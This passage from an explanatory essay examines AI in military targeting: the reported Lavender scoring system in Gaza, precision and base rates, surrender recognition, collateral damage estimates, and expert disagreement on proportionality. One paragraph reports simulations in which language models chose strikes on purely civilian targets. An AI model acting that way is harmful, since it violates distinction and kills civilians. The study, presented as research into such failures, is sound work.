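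A force can also improve precision by examining a smaller group with a higher base rate. If 30 per cent of the people it examines are fighters, the system in the top row reaches a precision of 79 per cent. But this works only if the reason for suspecting these people is independent of the evidence the system uses. If analysts select people because they phoned a known fighter, and the system then gives them high scores for the same calls, the force has counted the same evidence twice.

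### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known attempt to infer membership on a large scale is Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people. Most public knowledge of how the army used it comes from Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. The AI Incident Database holds a copy, titled *Lavender* (2024). Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They said the army treated Lavender's results almost like a human decision.

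Fortune (2024), citing the investigation without independently verifying its claims, reports that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, using information such as social media connections, and identified about 37,000 as suspects. Its training data reportedly included civil defence workers, who are civilians and normally do rescue work. A program that learns from such examples may treat a rescue worker's habits as signs that someone is a militant, and nothing inside the program would reveal the mistake.

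Officers told Abraham that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that figure came from checking a sample of people whom Lavender had marked, it is the system's precision, the share of marked people who were marked correctly, and Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked. The figure can hardly mean that Lavender correctly cleared 90 per cent of non-fighters across the whole population. Gaza had more than two million inhabitants, so wrongly marking a tenth of them would have produced about 200,000 suspects.

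The base-rate example therefore does not show that only 16 per cent of Lavender's suspects were fighters. If its precision really was 90 per cent, it wrongly marked only about 1 in 500 of Gaza's other inhabitants, though even this low error rate amounts to 3,700 people.

However, there are two reasons to be cautious about the 90 per cent figure. If the checkers relied on the same phone records and files as Lavender, they would have repeated some of its errors. Precision also depends on the score at which the army starts to treat someone as a suspect. If the army lowered that score to add another 10,000 people, and 60 per cent of them were fighters, the number of people wrongly marked would rise from 3,700 to 7,700 without any change to the software.

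The number of correct identifications also depends on what counts as "right". Suppose that 90 per cent of the 37,000 people marked did belong to an armed group, but only 70 per cent of those members had a fighting role. On the ICRC's view of the law, about 23,300 would be lawful targets and about 13,700 would not. On the American view, more might be lawful targets. Engineers cannot resolve this disagreement by collecting more data, because it is about which people the system should be looking for.

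### What can a reviewer learn in 20 seconds?

According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers early in the war had general approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the intelligence behind them. One source said staff often served as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target checking that the target was a man.

That check catches an error if the marked person is a woman, but not if the person is a man who shares a fighter's name or was given a fighter's old phone. An officer quoted in Ednews' *Interesting revelation* said he handled dozens of targets a day and had "zero added-value as a human". Another defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. He may have been right about the soldier, but a careful analyst with time to read the file would be a better comparison.

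Longer reviews would have been possible but would have taken much more staff time. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts could complete in about 23 days. Staff would also have had to check again before each strike that they had found the right man and that nothing had changed.

The investigation also reported that the army usually attacked marked men in their homes, often at night with their families present, because the men were easier to find there. A sleeping man is not taking part in hostilities, so he is a lawful target only if he belongs to an armed group. Such a strike depends entirely on the inference that he is a member, whereas a soldier who returns fire can rely on what he sees. An error also endangered people near him, since the army accepted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians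 for each junior operative, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024).

### The Israeli military's account

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. The military describes its information systems as tools for analysts. According to its statement in Dawn's *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets*, its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that each one meets the relevant definitions. In a response quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of operatives confirmed as eligible for attack.

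Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists and combines intelligence about individuals, but they disagree about whether it scores people and what analysts did before a strike. Both accounts of the reviews could be partly true, since an army's directive can require an independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it. If analysts generally did carry out full examinations, the 3,700 wrongly marked people would be errors in a draft list, and the analysts might have corrected many of them.

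RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems, but judges from the available evidence that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The six officers' testimony is detailed, but they are anonymous and may not have known how other units worked. No outside body has examined how the 90 per cent figure was calculated or established how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

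Later reporting does not fill this gap. In 2025 +972, Local Call and the Guardian obtained figures from an Israeli military database of militants' deaths, which the army confirmed exists. They calculated from these figures that at least 83 per cent of the dead in Gaza were civilians, according to Progressive Hub's *83% of those killed in Gaza are civilians, per Israel's own data*. This percentage is of little use for estimating Lavender's precision, because it includes people killed in strikes unrelated to Lavender, as well as bystanders, who can die even when the target is correctly identified.

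The same investigation suggests why precision would be hard to measure from the army's own reports. AURDIP's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a battalion in Rafah that killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, although an officer testified that all but two had been unarmed. Being unarmed does not prove that someone was a civilian, but if soldiers record nearly everyone they kill as a militant, a targeting system tested against their reports will seem nearly always right.

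### Reading what a person is doing

A weapon that looked only for hostile acts would not need to infer membership. Wood argues that where fighters do not wear uniforms, the law often requires soldiers to hold their fire until someone commits a hostile act, such as aiming a rifle at them. Software could look for an aimed rifle, but it would miss the lookout and the man on the phone. Wood suggests that a cautious program would treat such people as civilians unless it had conclusive evidence.

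Even recognising a rifle is difficult. Robert Sparrow (2016) notes in *Robots and respect* that a weapon would have to distinguish an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and that in some places men carry guns as a matter of honour.

Wood accepts that there will be mistakes like these and argues that using the weapon can still be lawful. In his example, an enemy headquarters in a city contains soldiers and between five and ten civilian workers. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the commander directs the attack at the headquarters in both cases, and must choose the drone if it would achieve the military aim with fewer civilian deaths. This is his reply to a possible objection that the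 drone singles out a cleaner whom the bomb would kill only incidentally.

This is persuasive if the commander would otherwise drop the bomb and the headquarters is a military objective. If he sent the same drone to search a village for armed men, he could not claim to have aimed at a building, and the attack would consist entirely of strikes on people the drone chose.

### Can a machine recognise surrender?

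The law protects even someone who is clearly a fighter once he surrenders. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Sparrow argues that surrender will be much harder for machines to recognise than a tank or a soldier. A program would have to detect that a man has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands, perhaps through smoke. The signals also vary between countries and types of unit. Tank crews, for instance, turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank.

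More fundamentally, Sparrow argues that surrender depends on intention. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so plain that the enemy could not reasonably miss it. People are good at reading such intentions in one another. They also have to judge whether a surrender is real, because pretending to surrender in order to attack is an old trick and a serious violation of the law. If a machine spared everyone who raised his hands, soldiers could raise theirs whenever it flew over and pick up their rifles once it had gone.

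Wood replies that the law does not require anyone to read minds. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the person surrendering is responsible for making that intention clear. The recognised signals, such as laying down arms and raising one's hands, are visible patterns, and Wood claims that some systems can already recognise them.

A machine does not need a theory of intention to spare a man who has thrown away his rifle and put up his hands. Sparrow's objection is stronger in less standard cases, such as a man with a broken arm who raises only one hand. Article 41 covers anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so a person can be protected even if a particular program fails to recognise him. To show that a system was good enough, testers would have to try it on people who surrender awkwardly and in bad light, as well as on actors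 who raise both hands.

Sparrow offers three possible standards for how well a system must perform, without choosing between them: as well as actual soldiers, as well as soldiers who take every reasonable care, or almost perfectly. Suppose that soldiers in the field mistakenly shoot 10 of every 100 people who try to surrender, and that soldiers who took every reasonable care would shoot 3. A machine that shot 5 would meet only the first standard. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should prefer the machine to the actual soldiers, but someone who thinks that each surrendering person is owed reasonable care could reject it, because a commander must take that care even if others take less.

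### The wounded

A wounded man may be unable to signal anything. Sparrow describes an unconscious soldier, separated from his comrades, whom a computer may be unable to tell from a soldier lying in ambush. A serious wound alone does not make an attack unlawful, since a man who has lost a leg and is still firing remains a lawful target.

Wood argues that the law takes account of what an attacker can know. A soldier clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the man in front of him, but the pilot of a fast jet cannot. The law therefore does not require the pilot to recognise a wounded man whom only the soldier could identify. Under this principle, known as the Rendulic rule, judges assess a commander by the information reasonably available to him at the time. The rule comes from a trial of German generals after the Second World War.

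Wood argues that the duty of precautions also covers the choice of weapon, so an army could not lower its obligations by buying weapons with poor sensors. A commander who knows that a drone cannot recognise the wounded must take this into account before sending it. This may matter little if the drone is searching for tanks, but if it is sent back over a trench that artillery has just shelled, many of the people it finds may be wounded.

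Lawyers also disagree about defenceless people who are neither wounded nor surrendering. The ICRC's commentary on Article 41 treats a defenceless adversary as out of the fight whether or not he has laid down his arms. Wood rejects this, because an unarmed man can still choose to fight. The rocket-team member washing in the river would probably remain a lawful target on Wood's reading, but he might be protected under the commentary's reading once an armed drone was hovering over him.

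### Could the weapon spare people or wait?

One way to avoid these problems is to forbid autonomous weapons from attacking people. John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, proposed limiting their targets to unmanned systems, forces that are firing, and the enemy's weapons rather than the people holding them. Some governments and campaigners want to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

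Sparrow accepts that such limits would help but thinks they would remove much of the weapons' military value. Troops would learn to stop firing when the machine came near, which they may lawfully do. He concedes that a machine able to silence enemy guns just by circling overhead would still be useful. Some danger would also remain under the limits, because destroying a tank's gun can kill the crew, who may be trying to surrender.

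The machine could instead refer the decision to a person before it attacks. If it did so every time, it would be a decision-support system and could not work when jamming cut the link. Sparrow objects that if it did so only in doubtful cases, it would first have to recognise which cases were doubtful, which takes the judgement it lacks. A crude rule might partly answer this objection. The machine could be programmed to refer any case where the person is lying down or not holding a weapon, without understanding why such people might be protected.

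How long the machine operates alone also matters. Sparrow compares a weapon on a "tight leash" to a torpedo. Whoever fires a torpedo can first check that the target ship has not surrendered, and if the crew surrenders while the torpedo is running, their deaths are a tragedy but not a crime. A weapon on a "long leash" searches a wide area for hours, and nobody has looked at the particular people it attacks. He suggests that if such a weapon cannot recognise surrender, using it may come close to ordering that there be no survivors, even though its user would be glad for the enemy to give up.

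The roboticist Ronald Arkin offers the most promising reply to Sparrow. A machine does not need to protect itself, so its designers can program it to take more risk to identify its target more reliably. When a man reaches into his coat, a frightened soldier may shoot him, but a machine could wait to see what he takes out.

An unconscious man and a patient ambusher may both lie still for an hour, so watching for longer may not help to tell them apart. But a machine can also go closer. Suppose that 100 men are lying motionless on a battlefield, 70 of them badly wounded and 30 in ambush. Drones that fire at all of them kill 70 people whom the law protects. If the drones instead fly up to each man and attack only those who shoot at them, the wounded are spared. If every ambusher shoots and half of them hit, the force loses 15 drones.

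A clever ambusher would let the drone pass and wait for the infantry behind it, so some of the risk the machine takes would fall on soldiers. Many attack drones also cannot wait long before their batteries run out. A remotely controlled drone has the same advantage as an autonomous one, because its pilot is in no danger either and can wait just as long while the radio link holds.

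## Can proportionality be calculated?

A drone may identify a fighter correctly and still not be allowed to fire, because the rule of proportionality protects civilians near him. Staff can estimate much of the expected civilian harm and some of the military advantage. They can't calculate whether the harm is excessive, because people disagree about how much harm a given advantage can justify.

### What goes on each side of the scale

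EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains that the relevant harm is that expected from a specific attack on a military objective. The treaty wording quoted in Gillard's *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018) includes civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these. Even harm alone has no single unit of measurement. An analyst might estimate that a strike will kill two people, injure five and cut off a clinic's electricity, but there is no agreed way to add these up.

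Because the proportionality rule applies to each attack, a ratio for a whole war can't show whether an army has obeyed it. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) reports that in December 2023 an Israeli military spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, described a ratio of two dead civilians for every Hamas fighter as "tremendously positive". He may have meant the proportionality of the war as a whole, which is a separate legal question. Suppose ten strikes kill one fighter each, and one of them also kills 20 civilians while the others kill none. The overall ratio is two civilians per fighter, but the strike that killed the civilians may still have been unlawful.

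Military advantage is harder to measure. Staff can estimate the chance that a bomb will destroy a bridge, and perhaps the chance that losing the bridge will delay an enemy column by six hours, but hours of delay and civilian deaths have no common unit. Experts have also discussed what counts as military advantage. The ICRC devoted a session of an expert meeting to how far protecting an attacker's own forces, or protecting civilians, should affect the assessment.

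Even a common unit would not settle the matter. Let *H* be the expected harm and *A* the advantage, both measured in lives. An attack is then unlawful if

*H* > *k* × *A*

where *k* is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this missing number a "coefficient" and remarks that nobody can say what it should be.

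Lawyers disagree on whether *k* should be above or below 1. If a strike would save ten lives, a *k* of 2 would permit 20 civilian deaths and a *k* of 0.5 would permit five. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, from the American policy institute JINSA, argues that "excessive" suggests a significant imbalance, so harm slightly greater than the advantage would not make an attack unlawful. The Israeli jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer proposes a stricter reading, that the advantage must be significantly more important than the harm.

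### How staff estimate civilian deaths

The best-developed calculation is the collateral damage estimate. Suppose the rocket team has parked its truck in a workshop below a flat, and the staff are considering bombing the building. The building and all the numbers are hypothetical.

The staff first estimate how far the weapon's blast and fragments will travel, and how likely they are to kill someone at each distance. They adjust for structures, because a thick wall may protect the neighbours and a weak one may collapse on people who would have survived the blast. They then estimate how many civilians will be in each place at the time of the strike. American forces have used a reference table of population densities for this, and a program nicknamed "Bugsplat" that estimates civilian harm from imagery and other data. Finally, the staff multiply the number of people in each place by their chance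 of dying and add up the results.

| Place, at night | Civilians present | Chance that each one dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat above the workshop | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| House next door | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| Street | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Total | 12 | | 4.0 |

At midday, with one person in the flat, two next door and ten in the street, the same bomb would kill two people on average. A smaller bomb that halved each person's chance of death would also reduce the night-time figure to two. But if eight relatives fleeing the fighting have moved into the flat, the night-time figure for the original bomb rises to 10.4. A better blast model would not reveal the relatives, and a table of typical population densities is least reliable where war has displaced people.

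Someone also has to decide which of the people present are civilians. Danielson and colleagues (2024) report five studies in which people tended to assume that unknown bystanders in a combat zone were enemies, and were therefore less concerned about collateral damage. If the staff mistook two of the four people in the flat for fighters, their estimate would fall from 4 to 2.4, although the bomb would be just as dangerous.

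Estimates often leave out secondary explosions, such as those of the rockets in the workshop, and later deaths, such as those of patients after a strike cuts off a hospital's power. The same average can also describe very different risks. Four expected deaths could mean that about four people will die, or that there is a 5 per cent chance of killing 80 people in a shelter.

### What a casualty cut-off decides

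The estimate can determine who has to approve the strike. A casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. With a cut-off of five, the local commander could approve the bomb at an estimate of 4 but would have to refer it upwards at 10.4. With a cut-off of zero, a strike in which the staff expect a civilian death can still go ahead, but only if a senior officer approves it.

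American collateral damage estimates at first dealt mainly with infrastructure, and only later with civilian deaths. American forces reportedly used a threshold of 30 civilian deaths in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the later campaign against Islamic State, the threshold varied with the type of target and the area's population density. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped these thresholds from its doctrine, saying they were ineffective.

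The best-known figure from Gaza is the 15 to 20 civilian deaths per junior operative that officers described to Yuval Abraham. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), by the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey, also cites a December 2024 New York Times investigation that reported Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters.

As the officers described it, the figure of 15 to 20 was an allowance as well as a cut-off. With a cut-off of 20, someone more senior has to decide on a strike with 21 expected deaths, but the junior commander still has to judge whether 19 would be acceptable. With an allowance of 20, 19 deaths are deemed acceptable in advance, regardless of what the particular fighter was doing or how easily the army could have found him alone.

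A cut-off cannot test proportionality because it measures only harm. With a cut-off of five, a local commander could approve four expected deaths to destroy one parked motorcycle, which would almost certainly be excessive. A strike with 12 expected deaths would need a general's approval but might be proportionate if it stopped a missile aimed at a crowded city.

Cut-offs can also distort the estimates. A commander who wants to avoid referring the workshop strike has a reason to assume that four people live in the flat, because with six the estimate would be 5.6. A cut-off for each strike also does not limit total civilian deaths. A force that carried out 1,000 strikes with four expected deaths each would kill about 4,000 civilians without referring any of the strikes to a senior officer.

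### Four deaths and three targets

Suppose that each of three strikes tonight would kill four civilians on average. With a cut-off of five, the same commander could approve all three. To make the comparison easier, suppose also that staff can express each strike's military advantage as the number of lives it would save.

The first target is a rocket team that will fire at a town within minutes. Its rockets would kill ten people on average, and a strike has an 80 per cent chance of stopping them, so striking would save eight more lives on average than waiting. Many people would accept four civilian deaths in this case. But eight is only twice four, so the strike would fail on Kremnitzer's reading if "significantly more important" meant at least three times as important. If the team had already fired and was driving home, the advantage would shrink to preventing whatever damage it might do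 another day.

The second target is a junior fighter asleep at home with his family. His group can replace him, so killing him would save only half a life on average. Four deaths would be eight times that advantage. If he leaves the house alone every morning, the force could wait a few hours and strike him without endangering his family.

The third is a commander whose death would save 20 lives. A strike on his home tonight has a 90 per cent chance of success, so it would save 18 lives on average. Intelligence suggests that he will walk down an empty street tomorrow, where a strike would be just as likely to succeed and would endanger no civilians. If he is 90 per cent likely to appear, waiting would save 16.2 lives on average. Striking tonight would therefore kill four civilians to save only 1.8 more lives than waiting, though four deaths might seem proportionate to the full 18.

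| Target | Expected civilian deaths tonight | Lives saved by striking tonight | Lives saved by waiting | Extra lives saved by not waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket team about to fire | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Junior fighter at home | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Commander, 90% likely to appear tomorrow | 4 | 18 | 16.2 | 1.8 |
| Commander, 30% likely to appear tomorrow | 4 | 18 | 5.4 | 12.6 |

The last two rows differ only in how likely the commander is to appear, but that difference may reverse the decision. Strictly speaking, the comparison with waiting falls under the duty of precautions. An attacker who asked only whether four deaths were excessive compared with 18 lives would overlook the option of waiting until the street is empty.

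Kremnitzer recommends choosing a later attack if it would achieve a similar advantage with less harm. He also suggests translating the advantage into lives saved as far as possible, and asking how many of our own civilians we would accept as a justified loss if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. Asking this could correct for favouring one's own side. However, the number of lives saved is still very uncertain, and Kremnitzer warns that people tend to exaggerate military advantage. An optimistic officer could raise the estimate for the junior fighter from half a life saved to five by assuming that the fighter will soon be promoted.

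### Do numbers and speed displace judgement?

Dorsey argues that decision-support systems affect targeting decisions more than many people think, even when a person makes the final decision and can correct errors. Proportionality requires the commander to reason legally and morally about a particular situation. Software translates parts of that reasoning into statistics and thresholds, and may leave out considerations that can't be quantified. The faster it produces targets, the less time people have to consider what it left out. A decision may then seem justified by the algorithm's output and still be unlawful.

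She sees this as part of a longer trend towards using numbers in warfare, in which cut-offs came before AI. She accepts that such systems can improve commanders' awareness and in some cases help protect civilians.

In the workshop example, a screen might show "expected deaths: 4, cut-off: 5" in green. Both numbers could be correct, but nothing on the screen would prompt the commander to ask whether the team could be attacked on the road in ten minutes, or whether anyone has recently moved into the flat.

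Supporters of calculation can reply that numbers make a commander's assumptions easier to see. If he writes that there are four people in the flat, a colleague can ask how he knows, but she has little to check if he writes only that the risk to civilians is "acceptable".

A force that estimates civilian deaths in numbers can also learn from its mistakes. Suppose it carries out 50 strikes, each expected to kill four civilians, and they kill 450 in total. The average is nine per strike, so the estimates were far too low. A single strike that killed nine would be much weaker evidence of poor estimating, because a reasonable estimate will sometimes turn out wrong.

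Numbers also make decisions easier to compare. An officer who accepts four deaths to save eight lives on Monday but refuses to accept two deaths to save eight on Tuesday should be able to explain the difference. There may be a good reason, such as a safer alternative on Tuesday, but without the numbers, nobody might have noticed that an explanation was needed.

This reply is convincing for the harm estimate, because investigators can count the dead afterwards. It is weaker for the estimate of military advantage, because nobody can observe the rockets a team would have fired if it had not been killed. It also assumes that staff have time to question the numbers, so Dorsey's warning applies most clearly to a commander who sees the green display for fifteen seconds.

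### Do experts agree about what is excessive?

If commanders' judgement needs protecting from numbers, its consistency matters. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested this on 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. No experiment can establish the right number of civilian deaths, so the researchers tested whether the experts agreed with one another, whether they responded to the importance of the target, and whether irrelevant details influenced them.

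Participants read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a relatively small air base. The descriptions ruled out any less harmful way of gaining the same advantage. Participants who considered the target legitimate could say that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, that it was permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or that it was permissible up to a number of civilian deaths, which they had to specify. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

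Three of the researchers, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, published the detailed results in a Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (2019). The table covers participants who named a number. For the headquarters, 66 academics and 99 officers did so.

| Maximum acceptable civilian deaths | Academics | Officers | American public |
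|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters: middle half of answers | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
| Air base: median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base: middle half of answers | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |

The academics and officers seemed to understand the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But they disagreed widely about how many deaths were acceptable. If a strike on the headquarters would kill 100 civilians, at least half of the academics would have allowed it and at least a quarter would have forbidden it.

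American academics and officers accepted more deaths than those from other countries, and disagreed more among themselves. The academics' fields and the officers' combat experience made no real difference. To measure agreement, Statman and colleagues divided the width of the middle half of the answers by the median, and treated a ratio of 1 or less as reasonable agreement. No group of experts achieved this. The closest were the non-American academics judging the headquarters, at 1.15, while American officers judging the same target had a ratio of 5.43. The limit of 1 is somewhat arbitrary, but a ratio above 5 would be hard to call agreement under any sensible limit.

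Some participants first had to judge an attack that would kill 30 civilians. Seeing this number influenced the answers of the public and of the academics, who know the law well, but the researchers found no such effect among the officers. This is mixed evidence for the worry that a displayed estimate or cut-off will sway commanders. Officers are the most likely to use such a display, but these officers were answering a questionnaire without time pressure.

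### How much of the disagreement is about values?

Some participants may have imagined a headquarters that directs the entire war, and others an office that the enemy could replace in a day. The lawyers Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen made a similar criticism of another survey, objecting that its scenarios lacked context. Just Security's *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think* responds to them. Kremnitzer suspects that some of the disagreement in the headquarters experiment came from different estimates of the advantage, and some from the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions.

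The experiment cannot separate disagreement about *A* from disagreement about *k*. In a follow-up, researchers could tell every participant that destroying the headquarters would save 200 soldiers' lives. The original disagreement was mostly about facts if the answers then ranged from 90 to 110, and mostly about values if they still ranged from 50 to 500.

The law professor Amichai Cohen objects for a different reason. He argues that proportionality was never meant to supply an exact number. In his view, civilians get most of their protection from the attacker's precautions and from investigations afterwards. No court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. Cohen notes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of violating proportionality, the attackers had also failed to take precautions.

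Statman and colleagues partly agree. Experts do converge on extreme cases, and the treaty's drafters may have intended "excessive" to cover only those. But the rule would then give little guidance on many strikes that commanders consider. Precautions can reduce the expected deaths, for example from ten to four, though someone must still decide whether four is excessive.

Later research suggests that values do explain part of the disagreement. Petrova (2026), in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, describes six studies by Julia Elad-Strenger, Daniel Statman and Thomas Kessler, with thousands of participants in Israel and the United States. In most, people read about a strike on a military headquarters in a populated area during a war of self-defence and named the highest morally acceptable number of civilian deaths. People on the political right consistently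 named higher numbers than those on the left, whether the enemy was a real rival, a strategic partner or an imaginary country. Participants who were shown data suggesting that their own political group accepted or opposed such deaths changed their beliefs about the group but not their own answers.

These studies extend the original experiment to politics but do not repeat its comparison of officers and academics. An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their judgements of proportionality responded to legally relevant facts but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences, so legal training evidently does not remove the influence of politics.

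### What could a machine learn from people who disagree?

The experiments weaken the assumption, often made by people who want a human to decide on proportionality, that human judgement is a reliable standard. If one qualified officer would approve a strike and another would refuse it, whether the civilians live depends partly on who is on duty, whereas a program could at least treat identical cases the same way.

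But its engineers would have to decide which answers it should learn. Suppose they train it on the 99 officers' answers about the headquarters. If the program minimises the average squared error, a common choice in machine learning, the best single answer is the mean, which is 11,448 deaths. If it minimises the average absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is 50. A few enormous answers can cause this gap, because a single answer of one million would add about 10,000 to the mean.

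Any sensible engineer would reject 11,448, but choosing 50 is still a moral choice. So is learning from officers, whose median was 50, rather than from academics, whose median was 125. With more data, the medians would be more precise, but they still would not show which group was right. The choice would also have wider effects than one officer's opinion, because a program that is too permissive affects every strike for which the force relies on it, not only those that one officer reviews.

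*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character. This might help in choosing and training commanders, but it would give engineers even less to use as training data.

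Some researchers have tested language models in simulated wars, though on an easier question than proportionality. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports 14-turn simulations in which models chose military actions. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90. Newer models have since replaced all three. Strikes on purely civilian targets violate distinction, so the models could have rejected them without weighing harm against advantage. A model that never attacked a purely civilian target might still accept 500 civilian deaths to destroy an air base.

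A test of proportionality could give a model the same two scenarios as the experts, then vary the importance of the target, the order of the scenarios and the mention of 30 deaths. A good model would accept more deaths for a more important target, and its answers would not change with the other two. Testing for agreement would be harder, because ten copies of the same model might all give the same answer but would count as one opinion, like the ten documents that all copied one database entry.

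## Does compassion make killing in war more restrained?

Many people who want a human to decide about killing care more about whether that person can feel pity than about how well he weighs civilian deaths. They may be making any of three claims. First, compassion may help soldiers obey the law, as when a man refuses to join in killing prisoners. Second, it may lead soldiers to spare people whom the law lets them kill, such as a member of a rocket team who is washing in a river. Third, the man in the river may have a right to have another human being make the decision, even if that person decides to shoot him.

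Evidence about how soldiers behave can help show whether compassion makes them obey the law or spare people. It can't settle whether anyone has a right to have a human decide whether to kill them, because that right is supposed to hold even if machines kill fewer people by mistake.

### Compassion, anger and the law

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller quotes Human Rights Watch as calling compassion "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". He replies that compassion cannot prevent mistakes and often fails to prevent deliberate killing. He cites a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

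Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who wants machines to take more risks before firing, also argues that soldiers' emotions are a reason to replace them with machines. In a statement published by The World (2013), he assumes that wars will continue and that armies will use autonomous weapons. He argues that battles often move too fast for people to make fully informed and rational decisions about killing, and he cites evidence that soldiers behave unethically. A machine would not kill out of fear, anger or revenge. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin concludes that machines could behave more ethically than soldiers, and that even imperfect machines could reduce civilian deaths if they did better than people.

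His evidence about soldiers comes from a survey for the US Army Surgeon General, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in August and September 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Duck of Minerva's *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* lists the main findings. About 10 per cent of respondents reported mistreating civilians, and only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels.

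These figures are worrying, but they compare angry soldiers with calmer ones, not soldiers with machines. "Mistreatment" here meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone without need. A drone can't hit or kick anyone, but that doesn't show it would shoot fewer civilians. Anger may also explain less of the mistreatment than the comparison suggests. If a quarter of the troops were very angry and exactly twice as likely as the rest to mistreat civilians, an overall rate of 10 per cent would mean that 16 per cent of the angry troops and 8 per cent of the others did so. Calming everyone down would then reduce the overall rate only to 8 per cent.

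Armies can also reduce anger without replacing soldiers. The Christian Science Monitor reports that long and repeated deployments made troops angrier and more likely to lash out at civilians, so shorter deployments might help. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reports that the army added more battlefield ethics to its training after the survey. Remote control is another option, since a pilot in no danger has less to fear.

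Heller's point about mistakes also counts against Arkin. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50 per cent for Afghanistan. Suppose soldiers kill 100 civilians, 70 by misidentifying them and 30 out of anger. A machine without anger would prevent the 30 deaths, but it would still kill 100 civilians if it misidentified people 43 per cent more often than soldiers do. In reality, many of the other 30 would be bystanders near a correctly identified target. A machine might kill them too, so a smaller increase in misidentification would be enough to cancel its advantage.

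Compassion might also prevent some misidentifications, because a soldier who hates the thought of killing a child has a reason to look twice. In *No Right To Mercy*, the philosopher Zając (2020) thinks that soldiers who are merciful to armed enemies are more likely to treat civilians and prisoners well, and that people may be psychologically unable to obey the law fully if they never show mercy. That would be a good reason to want compassionate soldiers, but he points out that it doesn't extend to machines, because a program could follow a rule against shooting prisoners without caring about them.

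### Soldiers who would not shoot

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer collects memoirs by soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when he saw a half-dressed man running along a trench, holding up his trousers. Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. At Anzio, Italy, in the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German enjoying the spring weather. They debated whether to kill him and decided to frighten him away.

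None of these enemies had surrendered or been wounded, so the usual reading of the law allowed the soldiers to kill them. A weapon that attacked every lawful target it found would have fired at all three.

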